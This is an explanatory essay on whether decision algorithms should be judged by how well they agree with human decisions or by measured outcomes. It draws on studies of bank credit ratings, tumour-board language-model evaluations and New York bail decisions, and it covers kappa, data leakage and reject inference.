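# Copying human decisions or improving on them: choosing the criterion by which an algorithm is judged

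## Two ways to train an algorithm and two ways to judge it

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use algorithms to make decisions or to advise the people who make them. Many of these algorithms learn from records of past cases, which often include both the decisions people made and the outcomes. A bank's loan files, for instance, show what its managers decided about each borrower and what became of the loan. A programmer can train a model to reproduce the managers' decisions, or to predict repayment so that the bank can lend wherever the prediction looks favourable. The two models may disagree about the same applicant, and judging which is better requires a standard for what makes a good lending decision.

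In *Managers Versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) trained several models to copy the risk ratings that managers at a large American bank gave to commercial borrowers. The best model reproduced more than 95% of the ratings, but they did not ask whether the ratings were good. They wrote that improving on human decisions is a separate question from replicating them and requires choosing a criterion. The choice is not obvious for a bank, which wants few defaults but may also have a social goal such as helping minority-owned businesses. They also criticized earlier researchers for attributing differences between human and algorithmic decisions to human bias, since the people might have had different aims from the algorithm's and there is no universally accepted measure of welfare.

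In Harding and Vasconcelos's paper, "accuracy" means the share of loans that the model and the manager rated the same. A model could score 100% on that measure and still be poor at predicting which firms will default, if the managers are poor at it too. Harding and Vasconcelos say their results leave open the possibility that a neural network that copied the managers less closely than their best model did could be better at predicting default.

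### Four terms

A decision rule is any procedure that turns the facts of a case into a decision. This definition is deliberately broad, and *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski 2019) takes a similar one from the statistician Abraham Wald, who counted any mapping from data to an action, whether or not it draws conclusions about the world. By that definition, a manager with settled habits, a formula and a neural network are all decision rules. A bank can score any of them by giving them the same files and examining their decisions.

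The training target is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, such as the manager's rating or whether the borrower repaid. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a book on fairness in machine learning, treats predicting human judgements and predicting outcomes as distinct kinds of automation. Software that grades essays the way teachers graded earlier ones replicates informal judgement, so nobody has to define a good essay. A college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades has to name an explicit target and defend it as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the college wants. Grades are a flawed proxy because they favour applicants who will take easy classes.

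The two kinds of target can overlap. The chapter points out that if people must use judgement to decide what counts as an instance of the outcome, a model that predicts the outcome is partly predicting human judgement. Lending is a mild example, because each bank sets its own definition of a default.

A loss function is a formula that assigns a penalty to each kind of error, and training makes the total penalty as small as possible. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) uses the simplest common choice, the square of the difference between the prediction and the truth. Under that formula, an error of three grades counts nine times as much as an error of one grade, whereas a count of mismatches would treat them alike. So even a programmer who only wants to copy managers has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

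A welfare criterion ranks results by how good they are for everyone who counts. It includes weights, such as how much a borrower's loss matters relative to the bank's, or profit relative to a social goal. It is easy to confuse with a loss function because both attach numbers to good and bad. But a loss function measures a model's errors during training, and the programmer may pick it for convenience, whereas a welfare criterion evaluates what happens once somebody acts. Manski treats the welfare function as a subjective statement of what the decision-maker wants to achieve, which more data cannot provide.

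Manski also separates descriptive analysis, meant to understand and predict how people actually decide, from prescriptive analysis, meant to find reasonable ways to decide. Training a model on managers' ratings is descriptive, but it becomes prescriptive, perhaps without anyone noticing, when the bank lets the model set the ratings.

### Training and judging are separate choices

A decision rule can be judged by how often it matches human decisions (the agreement criterion) or by the measured results of its own decisions (the outcome criterion). Either criterion applies to either kind of model, so a model trained to copy people can still be judged by its results.

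American bank supervisors already expect something like this. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the guidance adds, such analysis helps to evaluate the quality of that judgement. A model trained on managers' ratings relies on expert judgement about as heavily as a model can. (The guidance is not binding, and it leaves out generative AI.)

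An algorithm can't be judged by its agreement with human decisions in cases that no human has decided. The investment research firm Morningstar trained an algorithm on its fund analysts' past decisions and then applied it to funds that the analysts did not cover. *When Machine Comes to Town* reports that by February 2021 the analysts covered 3,227 funds and the algorithm 34,002. One can check whether the algorithm's ratings look sensible or whether the funds did well, but not whether the ratings match an analyst's.

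Models trained on outcomes need the same care, because the outcome they predict may differ from the one that determines whether they are useful. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict which older Americans would die between one and twelve months after a hip or knee replacement, since patients who die that soon go through the operation and recovery for almost no benefit. The model predicted deaths, but the researchers wanted to avoid futile operations and free money for patients who would benefit more. They therefore simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients at middling risk. They estimated that across Medicare, the public insurer for the elderly, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year.

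How an algorithm is trained limits what a later change of criterion can achieve. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, notes that when a forecasting method is fixed, changing the formula that evaluates it only changes how forecasts rank and which actions people take on them. Using the same formula in training changes what the model learns. A bank can therefore switch criteria after training, but it can only choose among decisions that the model's output still allows it to tell apart.

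Outcome criteria can also conflict, though they do not always. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting (deciding whom to lend to and on what terms) earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting, with default rates 6.8% lower. Because the algorithm did better on both criteria, a lender need not decide which matters more, as it must in the constructed example that follows.

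### Six firms, three loans

A hypothetical bank has enough money to lend to three of six firms. It loses 5,000 on each default. The firms differ in how likely they are to default, and the bank mostly gains more from riskier firms if they repay.

| Firm | Chance of default | Gain if the firm repays | Expected profit | Managers | Fewest defaults | Most profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 300 | 194 | fund | fund | |
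| B | 4% | 500 | 280 | | fund | |
| C | 5% | 1,000 | 700 | fund | fund | fund |
| D | 8% | 1,500 | 980 | | | fund |
| E | 10% | 1,400 | 760 | | | fund |
| F | 20% | 1,500 | 200 | fund | | |

Expected profit is the chance of repayment times the gain, minus the chance of default times 5,000. For firm D, that is 92% of 1,500 (1,380) minus 8% of 5,000 (400), or 980. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) frames a bank's decision the same way and notes that a bank that wants only profit and has no budget limit should grant every loan with a positive expected profit. All six loans here meet that test, so without the limit of three, the profit rule would fund them all. A bank that wanted only to avoid defaults would lend to nobody unless it had a quota to fill, so "fewest defaults" seems a sensible instruction here only because the bank has three loans to make.

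| Decision rule | Firms funded | Same decision as the managers | Expected profit | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, or a perfect copy of them | A, C, F | 6 of 6 | 1,094 | 0.27 |
| Fewest defaults | A, B, C | 4 of 6 | 1,174 | 0.11 |
| Most profit | C, D, E | 2 of 6 | 2,440 | 0.23 |

Each of the last three columns puts a different rule first. The default rule agrees with the managers on four firms: it funds A and C as they did, and turns down D and E as they did. The profit rule agrees with them on only two, funding C and refusing B. Anyone scoring by agreement would call the profit rule the worst of the lot. It earns more than twice what the managers earn, and with fewer expected defaults, 0.23 against 0.27. In this example, in fact, ranking the rules by agreement gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by profit. (I.e. a bank that used agreement as its guide to profit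 would have picked the worst rule available.)

Both outcome rules use the same default probabilities, so one model, trained once on whether past borrowers repaid, could serve either. The bank would then sort the firms by risk or by expected profit. When a bank's aims may change, Gans recommends training the model only to estimate probabilities accurately and applying the preferences later. He proves that under certain conditions this does at least as well as building the preferences into training, whatever the aims turn out to be, though it can do worse when people have trouble using the probabilities to make the right decision.

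It also takes more than probabilities. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), whether prediction is enough depends on whether the institution knows enough to put a value on each alternative decision. In the example, the gains and the 5,000 supply those values. Without them, a bank would know that D is twice as likely to default as B but could not tell that D is the better loan.

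### What the example takes for granted

The profit rule's win depends on two assumptions: the probabilities are right, and the listed goals are complete. Most of the dispute over whether algorithms should copy human decisions or improve on them is about these assumptions.

The 2,440 is the profit the bank should expect if its estimated probabilities of default are correct. The profit rule is an example of what Manski calls "as-if optimization", which means estimating the unknowns and then doing what would be best if the estimates were true. He argues for testing such a rule against every state of the world that the decision-maker considers possible, including those that the model leaves out. Here a plausible state would change the answer. If F's true chance of default were 12% and not 20%, its expected profit would be 720, and it would replace C on the profit rule's list. The managers may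 have met F's owners and know something that points to the lower risk. Facts that the person knows but the data don't include are called private information.

Private information about F can explain why the managers chose F, but it can't by itself explain why they chose A. Suppose they knew that F was certain to repay. Their three loans would then earn 2,394, which is still 46 less than C, D and E, because they also chose A over D and E. Even if A was certain to repay, it would bring in only 300, so the managers would need to have known something bad about both D and E. The bank can't check this in its own files, because it never lent to D or E and so never saw whether they would have repaid.

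Treating the probabilities as facts about the firms raises a further difficulty. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather, but someone choosing whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dances cause rain. Kleinberg and colleagues list judging borrowers' creditworthiness among the umbrella problems, which seems right for a simple loan on fixed terms. But commercial lenders frequently renegotiate a loan's terms along the way, as Harding and Vasconcelos note. Whether a firm defaults then depends partly on how the bank treats it, and a single figure such as 8% doesn't show this.

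In the example, the managers do worse than either rule on both profit and defaults, so their choice is worse however the bank weighs the two, as long as it wants more profit and fewer defaults. If the probabilities are correct, the managers either made a mistake or had another goal that the table leaves out, such as supporting a minority-owned firm, and it is impossible to tell which from their decisions alone.

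## The case for reproducing what people decide

The basic case for judging an algorithm by its agreement with human decisions is that a faithful copy preserves the influence of whatever reasons people had, good or bad. A bank that instead replaces its managers with a profit rule assumes that their unprofitable-looking loans were mistakes and served no unrecorded goal. The case for agreement is stronger where the bank can learn little from outcomes.

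### When outcomes are scarce

The car-lending experiment in *Rise of the Machines* could score people and an algorithm on profit and defaults. Commercial loans are harder to score this way. Harding and Vasconcelos had 37,449 ratings but only 359 defaults, a rate below 1%. Defaults are rare partly because lenders renegotiate loans. A firm heading for default in June may get easier terms in May, and the records will then show a loan that never defaulted, though the firm was just as risky as before. Harding and Vasconcelos gave both the small number of defaults and renegotiation as reasons to ignore defaults and model only the managers' decisions.

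The numbers at least partly support them. Their best model gave a different rating from the manager in 1,535 cases. If those loans defaulted at the average rate, there were about 15 defaults, too few to tell whether the model or the managers had judged the risk better.

Cancer treatment decisions are also hard to judge by their outcomes. Hospitals send difficult cases to a tumour board, a panel of specialists that agrees on a treatment. The patient's outcome may take years to emerge, and nobody ever learns how the same patient would have done on a different treatment. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies covering 3,845 patients. In 29 of the studies, researchers scored language models by comparing their recommendations with a board's actual decisions.

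At least one bank supervisor accepts agreement on similar grounds. The European Central Bank, which must approve the models that large euro-area banks use to calculate their capital, allows "shadow rating" models, which are trained to reproduce an outside agency's ratings instead of predicting the bank's own defaults. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects a bank to justify that choice and to decide in advance how closely the model must match the agency's ratings. The bank should test how well the model predicts defaults among its own borrowers. If it has too few defaults for that, it should at least test how well the model predicts the agency's ratings.

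Researchers who build credit models also judge them by how well they match existing ratings. *CreditXAI* (2025) uses a system of language-model agents to rate companies' credit. Combining two kinds of agent raised its accuracy on the rating categories from 64.7% to 71.3%.

A more formal defence of agreement comes from data labelling. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) assumes that nobody has a verified set of correct answers, because experts are expensive and often unavailable. The researcher leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person better matches the remaining annotators. If the model does better than at least half of the annotators, the researcher may use it in their place. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which uses agreement between raters to evaluate the scoring of students' answers, reports the test's results: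 at least one of six language models could replace the annotators in nine of ten datasets.

What makes this test attractive is that it holds the model to the same standard as a person. Nobody demands that a new annotator be provably right before joining the group, only that they do the job about as the others do. (The others may all be wrong in the same way, and the test can't detect that.)

### Unwritten goals and settled policy

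Even with plentiful data on outcomes, there would be a case for reproducing human decisions, because the outcome a bank measures may be only part of what its staff were trying to achieve. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes practitioners who supplemented predictive scores with business rules or political reasoning. They also drew on their own experience, especially when a model fell short of its makers' claims. A model trained only on repayment would leave out all of these considerations.

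Tumour boards also consider facts that are missing from the written case. One study in the review by Konzmann and colleagues found that a language model often disagreed with the board because the doctors had taken into account the patient's frailty or the hospital's limited resources, which the model was not given.

A model can copy a goal only if its inputs contain some information related to that goal. Harding and Vasconcelos's data contain nothing about the owners' backgrounds, so if the managers favoured minority-owned firms, a model copying their decisions would pick up that preference only through other characteristics those firms share.

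The argument from unwritten goals also fits lending decisions better than risk ratings. A bank may have good reasons to lend to a risky firm, but they don't justify rating the firm as safe. The ECB says that a bank's rating scale for borrowers must reflect only the risk of default, and that a bank copying ratings that reflect anything else should adjust them first.

Continuity may be the better argument for copying risk ratings. The bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied judges its rating managers by how much risk it takes on and its loan officers by how much business they bring in, so the people who want a deal don't rate its risk. A model that copies the managers' ratings preserves this arrangement, and nobody has to specify how many lost deals are worth one avoided default. The bank can use such a model without claiming that the arrangement is the best one for itself or its borrowers.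 If the bank only wants the ratings it already gets, but faster and cheaper, then agreement with the managers is the right test.

### How closely a model can copy bank managers

The 37,449 ratings cover 4,414 business customers, mostly on the West Coast of the United States, from January 2010 to December 2018. For each rating, a scorecard first calculated a preliminary score from the firm's characteristics, from 1 (very safe) to 15 (very risky). A manager then reviewed the file, including soft information such as the quality of the firm's management, and gave a final rating on the same scale. The bank uses the final rating when it decides whether to lend.

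Managers changed the scorecard's rating 16,923 times, raising the assessed risk in 10,576 cases and lowering it in 6,347. Most of the changes were in the middle of the scale, but some were large, and a few firms went from a 7 to a 13.

Harding and Vasconcelos gave their models the scorecard's rating, ten financial figures, eight categorical facts such as the firm's industry, and seven graded opinions about the firm. They tried four kinds of model:

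- Multinomial LASSO adds up weighted inputs to get a probability for each rating, with a penalty that removes inputs that contribute little.
- A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units that can represent complicated combinations. Theirs had three hidden layers.
- A random forest grows many decision trees, in this case 500, each on a different random sample of the data, and lets them vote.
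- Gradient boosting also uses trees but grows them one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones.

They tested the models with five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The table adds a rule they did not include, which is to leave every scorecard rating unchanged.

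| Rule | Matches the managers | Without the scorecard rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rate every loan 9, the most common rating | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Multinomial LASSO | 53.7% | 47.3% |
| Leave the scorecard rating unchanged | 54.8% | – |
| Neural network | 93.4% | 90.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Random forest | 95.9% | 94.6% |

When the forest differed from the managers, it was off by one notch about two-thirds of the time. The neural network matched the managers almost as often, but its misses tended to be larger. The scorecard's rating was by far the most useful input, followed by the financial figures. The forest did nearly as well without the scorecard's rating because the financial figures contain much of the same information.

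They also trained a separate forest on each year's ratings. Accuracy rose from 91.2% in 2010 to 96.4% in 2018, though not in every year. They interpret this as managers becoming "more algorithmic", perhaps because the scorecard improved or because managers relied on it more, but they say they can't tell which. They don't report how often managers left the scorecard's rating unchanged each year. If that share rose too, managers became easier to copy partly because they changed fewer ratings.

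A bank's managers may share one policy that an algorithm can copy, or each may have their own. Where human judgement sets the training target, the ECB wants banks to check regularly that different people don't label cases in systematically different ways. Harding and Vasconcelos looked for managers whose ratings the forest predicted unusually badly and found 14 out of 328 at the 5% significance level. A test at that level would flag about 16 by chance even if no manager differed from the rest. The result is therefore weak evidence that anyone stands out, although Harding and Vasconcelos conclude that a small number of managers account for most of the deviations. It helps the case for copying, because it suggests that the managers mostly share one policy.

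### What 95.9% is worth

Harding and Vasconcelos compare their models with the 23.85% accuracy of always guessing the most common rating. This is standard practice in machine learning, but it is a very weak baseline for a bank that already has a scorecard. Leaving every scorecard rating unchanged matches the managers in 20,526 cases, or 54.8%. The LASSO matches them less often than that, even though the scorecard's rating was one of its inputs.

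Medical researchers face the same problem. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 107 cases of cancer of the pancreas, bile ducts and nearby organs that a hospital's tumour board had decided. On their first answers, the models matched the board in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases. But the board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched it in 72.0% of cases, only one case fewer than the best model.

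Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this problem. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept using the ratings as often as before but assigned them at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that always answers "chemotherapy" gets 0. The best model in the study by Jo and colleagues gets 0.43 on its first answers, because it identified some of the patients the board sent to surgery. For the bank, chance agreement is about 14% to 15%. The unchanged scorecard has a kappa of about 0.47 and the random forest about 0.95, so the forest still leads after correcting for chance.

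What kappa measures depends on whose judgments are being compared. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (Sachan, Miller and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a procedure for language models that help to underwrite small-business loans. Human evaluators mark each of the model's decisions "agree" or "disagree", and developers keep retraining the model until, among other conditions, a version of kappa for several raters passes a threshold. But this kappa measures how much the evaluators agree with each other, not with the model, so it would reach its maximum of 1 even if they all marked the same half of the model's decisions "disagree".

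A better test of the forest is how it does on the 16,923 ratings that managers changed. Even if all 1,535 of its misses fell on those, it would still have matched 15,388 of them, or 90.9%, so it was doing much more than repeating the scorecard.

Knowing how often two managers agree with each other would also help. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which uses a language model to label undesirable behaviour in AI systems' responses, found that people agreed with the model nearly as often as they agreed with each other, on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71) compared with 88.9% (kappa 0.76). Harding and Vasconcelos report no files that two managers rated separately. Without such files, nobody can measure agreement between managers or run the alternative annotator test on this bank.

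The bank could easily have two managers rate the same files independently. If the forest can really predict 95.9% of ratings without data on which manager gave them, and files reach managers more or less at random, the two managers should agree at least 92% of the time (0.959 squared). If they agree less often, something other than the managers' shared judgement is contributing to the forest's accuracy.

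The most likely explanation is that many customers were rated more than once. The average firm has eight or nine ratings in the data, and some have more than 50. Harding and Vasconcelos do not say that they kept all of a firm's ratings in the same fold. If they didn't, the forest could often match a firm to its other ratings in the training data and give it the same rating again. The trees were well suited to this because each could split the data until a branch held only five ratings, fewer than the average firm has.

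This would also help to explain an odd result. When they removed both the scorecard's rating and all the financial figures, the forest still matched 85.3% of the ratings, with only 15 coded answers about each firm to work from. They attribute this to the forest's ability to find complex relationships between variables. That may be right, but 15 coded answers could also be enough to single out many of the firms.

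The yearly forests partly address this worry. Each used only about 4,160 ratings, so a firm had fewer chances to appear in both the training and the test data, and accuracy still stayed above 90%. But a firm with more than 50 ratings over nine years averages more than five a year, so it could still appear in both. Holding out whole firms would settle the question, as would comparing the model with the simplest rule for returning customers, repeating the last manager's rating. Recognising old customers is useful for renewals, but it shows very little about how the model would rate a firm it has never seen.

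The inputs may also reflect some of the bank managers' judgement. The seven graded opinions are the bank's own assessments. One grades how a firm's management responded to a downturn, giving a B to those who warned the bank and cooperated but didn't act decisively. Whoever enters that grade may already have a view of how risky the firm is. The bank's managers can also revise balance-sheet information, such as the value of a firm's property, and so change the scorecard's rating before they officially adjust it. Harding and Vasconcelos acknowledge this and say they can't observe it.

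Seeing a person's answer can make a model agree with it more often, as *Fin-Bias* (2026) found with investment ratings. When the analyst's rating was removed from the text, the leading commercial language models averaged agreement scores in the mid-80s to low 90s. When the rating was left in, scores rose sharply across commercial and open models, and many averaged above 90%. The bank's graded opinions are a much weaker hint, and they don't seem to matter much here, since dropping them together with the categorical facts lowered the forest's score by only 0.6 percentage points when it still had the scorecard. The revised balance sheets could matter more, because they affect both the scorecard's rating and the financial figures.

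### Does the bank still need its managers?

Harding and Vasconcelos conclude that the bank could process loans faster and more cheaply without human managers, "with very comparable results", and that it is hard to argue that managers are essential for this task. If the accuracy holds up for new customers, they are right in one sense. A formula gave the same answer as the managers for most of these ratings, which counts against the common defence of discretion that experienced people see things in a file that no formula could capture.

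But "comparable results" here means comparable ratings, and ratings can be predictable without being right. If managers had rated every restaurant two notches too risky, the forest would learn to make the same error and score well, while a model that rated restaurants correctly would score worse.

High agreement doesn't show that anyone should be adjusting the scorecard's ratings, because the forest could match 95.9% of the managers' ratings whether or not notching makes them more accurate. If notching does improve accuracy, a cheap copy of the managers is worth having. Otherwise, the bank needs only the scorecard.

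Notching may not always help. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lender overrides are either no better than random or systematically favour groups that are already advantaged. Random overrides would be hard to copy, so if the forest's accuracy is genuine, they can't account for much of the notching at this bank. But a model can copy favouritism very well, because it is regular.

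Although there were only 359 defaults, they could help here. Managers changed 45% of the ratings, so about 160 of the defaults would fall among the changed ratings if those firms defaulted at the average rate. That may be enough for a rough check of whether firms that managers marked as riskier defaulted more often than others with the same scorecard rating, although renegotiation would make the result less clear. The shortage of defaults is a good reason not to rank the forest against the managers, but a weaker reason not to check the managers at all.

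A high average can also hide the cases that matter most. In *Rise of the Machines*, people and the algorithm performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans but differed on riskier and more complex ones. The forest's 1,535 misses are only 4.1% of the ratings, but they may include the firms a manager had private information about. An agreement score counts a harmless one-notch difference the same as a disastrous one. According to Konzmann and colleagues, only 4 of the 31 tumour-board studies systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically significant ones. They want researchers to move on to trials of whether a model improves doctors' decisions.

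The agreement criterion can't recognise such an improvement. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested a language-model system on 500 insurance cases, and it matched the experts' decisions in 96% of them. Their results give human underwriters 100%, with the note "Ground truth by definition". The most that any system can do on this test is tie. (Individual underwriters would presumably fall short of 100% as well, since a senior reviewer had to settle the cases on which the experts disagreed.)

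Scoring an algorithm by its agreement with human decisions can penalize good advice. In the small trial reported in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, doctors made their own decisions before seeing a language model's advice, and could revise those decisions afterwards. For one of the 17 patients, the advice identified a follow-up examination that nobody had done, and the board improved its plan. An agreement score based on the board's original decision would have counted that advice as an error. The trial is too small to establish how often this happens. Even an algorithm trained only to copy people can sometimes outperform them, because it leaves out their inconsistencies, but an agreement score would count those differences as errors too.

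Managers also do things that a predicted rating doesn't replace. Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* reports that people still sign off on how banks account for the risk of unpaid loans, because regulators and auditors need an explanation of each estimate and of why estimates differ between loans. Knowing that managers would probably have given the same rating does little to explain it.

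Once the forest replaced the managers, the bank would stop collecting new human ratings. The model would keep applying the policy of 2010 to 2018 to firms in a different economy, and the bank would have no new human decisions to compare with the model's.

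## The case for optimising a measured outcome

A bank that has replaced its managers with a model can still judge the model by whether borrowers repay. Supporters of the outcome criterion consider this the better test in any case, because a decision to lend rests on a prediction that the borrower will repay. The borrower's later behaviour shows whether that prediction was right, while a second manager's opinion shows only whether two people predict alike.

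The argument works best for decisions that depend on a single prediction. Bail decisions come close, which is why *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies them. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision is not about guilt or punishment, and New York law tells judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The argument applies much less well to sentencing, because the judge also weighs things like retribution and remorse, which nobody records. An algorithm that predicted reoffending better than the judge would therefore not necessarily choose better sentences.

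### Whom New York's judges released

The study covers 758,027 defendants who faced a bail decision in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check, trained their model on 443,751 and tested it on 110,938. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released later missed a court date. (The paper calls this "crime" for convenience, so its "crime reductions" in New York are reductions in missed court dates.)

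The model uses gradient boosting, the tree-based method that came second in copying the bank managers' decisions. Its inputs are the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including any missed court dates. It learned only from released defendants, since jailed defendants cannot miss a court date. It estimates the probability that each defendant will miss one.

When one released defendant who missed court and one who didn't are picked at random, the model gives the higher risk to the one who missed court about 71% of the time. Machine learning researchers often evaluate a model no further than this. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that such a figure doesn't show whether the model would improve a court's decisions. That depends on how the model's ranking of defendants compares with the judges' ranking. If judges already ranked defendants perfectly, even an excellent model would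 add nothing, and if they released people at random, even a poor one would help.

The two rankings differ most for the riskiest defendants. The model gave the riskiest 1% an average predicted risk of missing court of 62.6%, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, and police arrested 62.7% for a new offence before their cases ended. The rate of missed court is somewhat below the model's prediction, so the judges may have had a little information that the model lacked, but it is still nearly four times the average for released defendants.

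### Bad predictions or a high bar?

These figures don't yet prove that the judges made a mistake. They may have known how risky these defendants were and released them anyway, because they thought only a higher risk justified jail. Court records contain the judges' decisions but not their estimates of the risk, so one judge's cases aren't enough to tell whether that judge made a mistake.

Which judge a defendant gets depends mostly on who is working that day, so within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group's release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower. If all judges ranked defendants by risk and differed only in how much risk they would accept, the extra defendants detained by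 the stricter group would be comparable to the riskiest defendants released by the most lenient group.

Stricter judges could have drawn all their extra detentions from the 12% of defendants the model ranked as riskiest, but only 33.2% came from that group. The rest came from lower in the ranking, while defendants at the top were released.

The model could still have been wrong about who was riskier. To test this, the researchers used a method they call contraction. They started with everyone the lenient judges had released and counted people as jailed in order of predicted risk, highest first, until as many were in jail as under a stricter group of judges. Because all these people had been released, the researchers knew which of them had missed court. One stricter group had jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the same number in the model's order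 would have reduced them by 20.1%, and jailing only an extra 2.8% in that order would have matched the judges' 9.9%. On average across the four stricter groups, following the model's order would have taken 48.2% as many extra detentions as the judges made to get the same reduction.

This is the best evidence in the study, because it doesn't depend on guessing what anyone in jail would have done if released. It does assume that the lenient judges have no special skill at reading people. If they did, the defendants they released would be safer than their records suggest, and the model's good results would be partly due to the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on people released by the lenient judges and testing its predictions on people released by stricter ones. If the first group had been unusually safe, the model should have predicted too few missed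 court dates in the second. Its predictions were about right for all four groups of stricter judges.

### Ranking everyone again

Contraction can only put more people in jail. To use the model fully, a court would let it rank all defendants, jailing some whom judges released and releasing some whom they jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated this too. At the judges' own release rate, the model would reduce missed court dates by 24.7%. Alternatively, the court could keep missed court dates at their current level and cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to about 15%. The published version, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), gives the reduction in jailing as 41.9%, while the working paper gives 41.8% in one place and 42.0% in another.

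Each of the two figures comes from holding one result fixed and improving the other. So, as in the six-firm example, the comparison comes out the same however the court weighs the two results, unless the judges had other goals. The court would still have to weigh them to decide how many people to release.

The model did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases, so the gains don't come from a few bad judges. They also don't depend much on advanced methods, since gradient boosting gained only 25% more than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The researchers repeated the exercise with 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties across the country, this time counting new arrests as well as missed court dates. The gains were smaller but still large, with 18.8% less crime at the same release rate, or 24.5% fewer people in jail at the same crime rate.

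These simulations all assume that judges would always follow the ranking. Real judges would sometimes overrule it, for better or worse, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that only a trial could show the effect.

### What would the others have done?

The main objection to the outcome criterion is that outcomes are missing for people whom the algorithm would have released or approved but the decision-maker jailed or refused. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court or whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To simulate the full ranking, the researchers had to impute (estimate) these outcomes, which they did by assuming that jailed defendants would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar records.

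In their example of how this could go wrong, judges can see gang tattoos, which the data don't record. Young defendants with tattoos are much riskier, and judges never release them. Outcomes are therefore known only for young defendants without tattoos, and a model trained on those outcomes will wrongly predict that the rest are safe to release. The simulated gains would come from leaving out information that the judges were right to use.

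Two checks suggest that this accounts for only part of the gains. Re-ranking everyone amounts to a series of swaps, in which the court jails a risky person it had released and releases a safer one it had jailed. Only the releases require an imputed outcome, and most of the gain came from jailing the riskier people.

The other check makes the imputed outcomes progressively worse. At each level of predicted risk, the researchers assumed that the share of defendants the most lenient judges released would behave as predicted. For everyone else at that level, they multiplied the predicted risk by a factor and raised the factor step by step. In the worst case, they assumed that every defendant whom even the lenient judges would have jailed would miss court. The model then kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, leaving reductions of about 14% and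 18%. These are much smaller than the headline figures but hard to dismiss, given how unfavourable the assumption is.

Lenient judges matter because they leave fewer outcomes missing. A judge who released everybody would leave none missing. No such judge exists, but a researcher can plot how often released defendants miss court against judges' release rates, then extend the line to 100%. The researcher no longer has to assume that jailed and released people with similar records behave alike, but does have to assume that the line keeps its shape where there are no data. That is easier to believe if the most lenient judges release 95% of defendants than if they release 60%.

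Lenders have had the same problem for as long as they have used statistical scores. Their solution, called reject inference, has several versions.

| Method | What the lender does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Trains on accepted applicants, counting those who resemble refused ones more heavily | Accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded facts repay equally often |
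| Parcelling | Groups refused applicants by score and assigns each group the default rate of accepted applicants with that score, usually scaled up | The lender has picked the right amount to scale up by |
| Joint modelling | Estimates acceptance and default together, so that surprising acceptances inform the estimate of risk | Something affected acceptance but not repayment, such as which officer got the file (or else the unexplained parts follow a particular statistical distribution) |
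| Credit bureau records | Looks up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders | Those loans had similar terms, and the applicants who got them resemble those who got none |
| Trial lending | Lends to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse | Very little, if the sample is large enough, but the lender pays for the defaults |

Parcelling is close to the worst-case exercise in the bail study, but a lender typically settles on one factor, while Kleinberg and colleagues reported results for a range of factors. Reweighting is the weakest remedy against private information because it assumes that no relevant private information exists.

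Some of these methods also need at least a few accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. In the six-firm example, the bank never lent to D or E. If it has funded other firms with similar accounts, it can estimate how D and E would have done. If it has always refused such firms, reweighting fails because there are no similar borrowers to weight, and parcelling is guesswork. The bank would then have to look at other lenders' records or make some trial loans.

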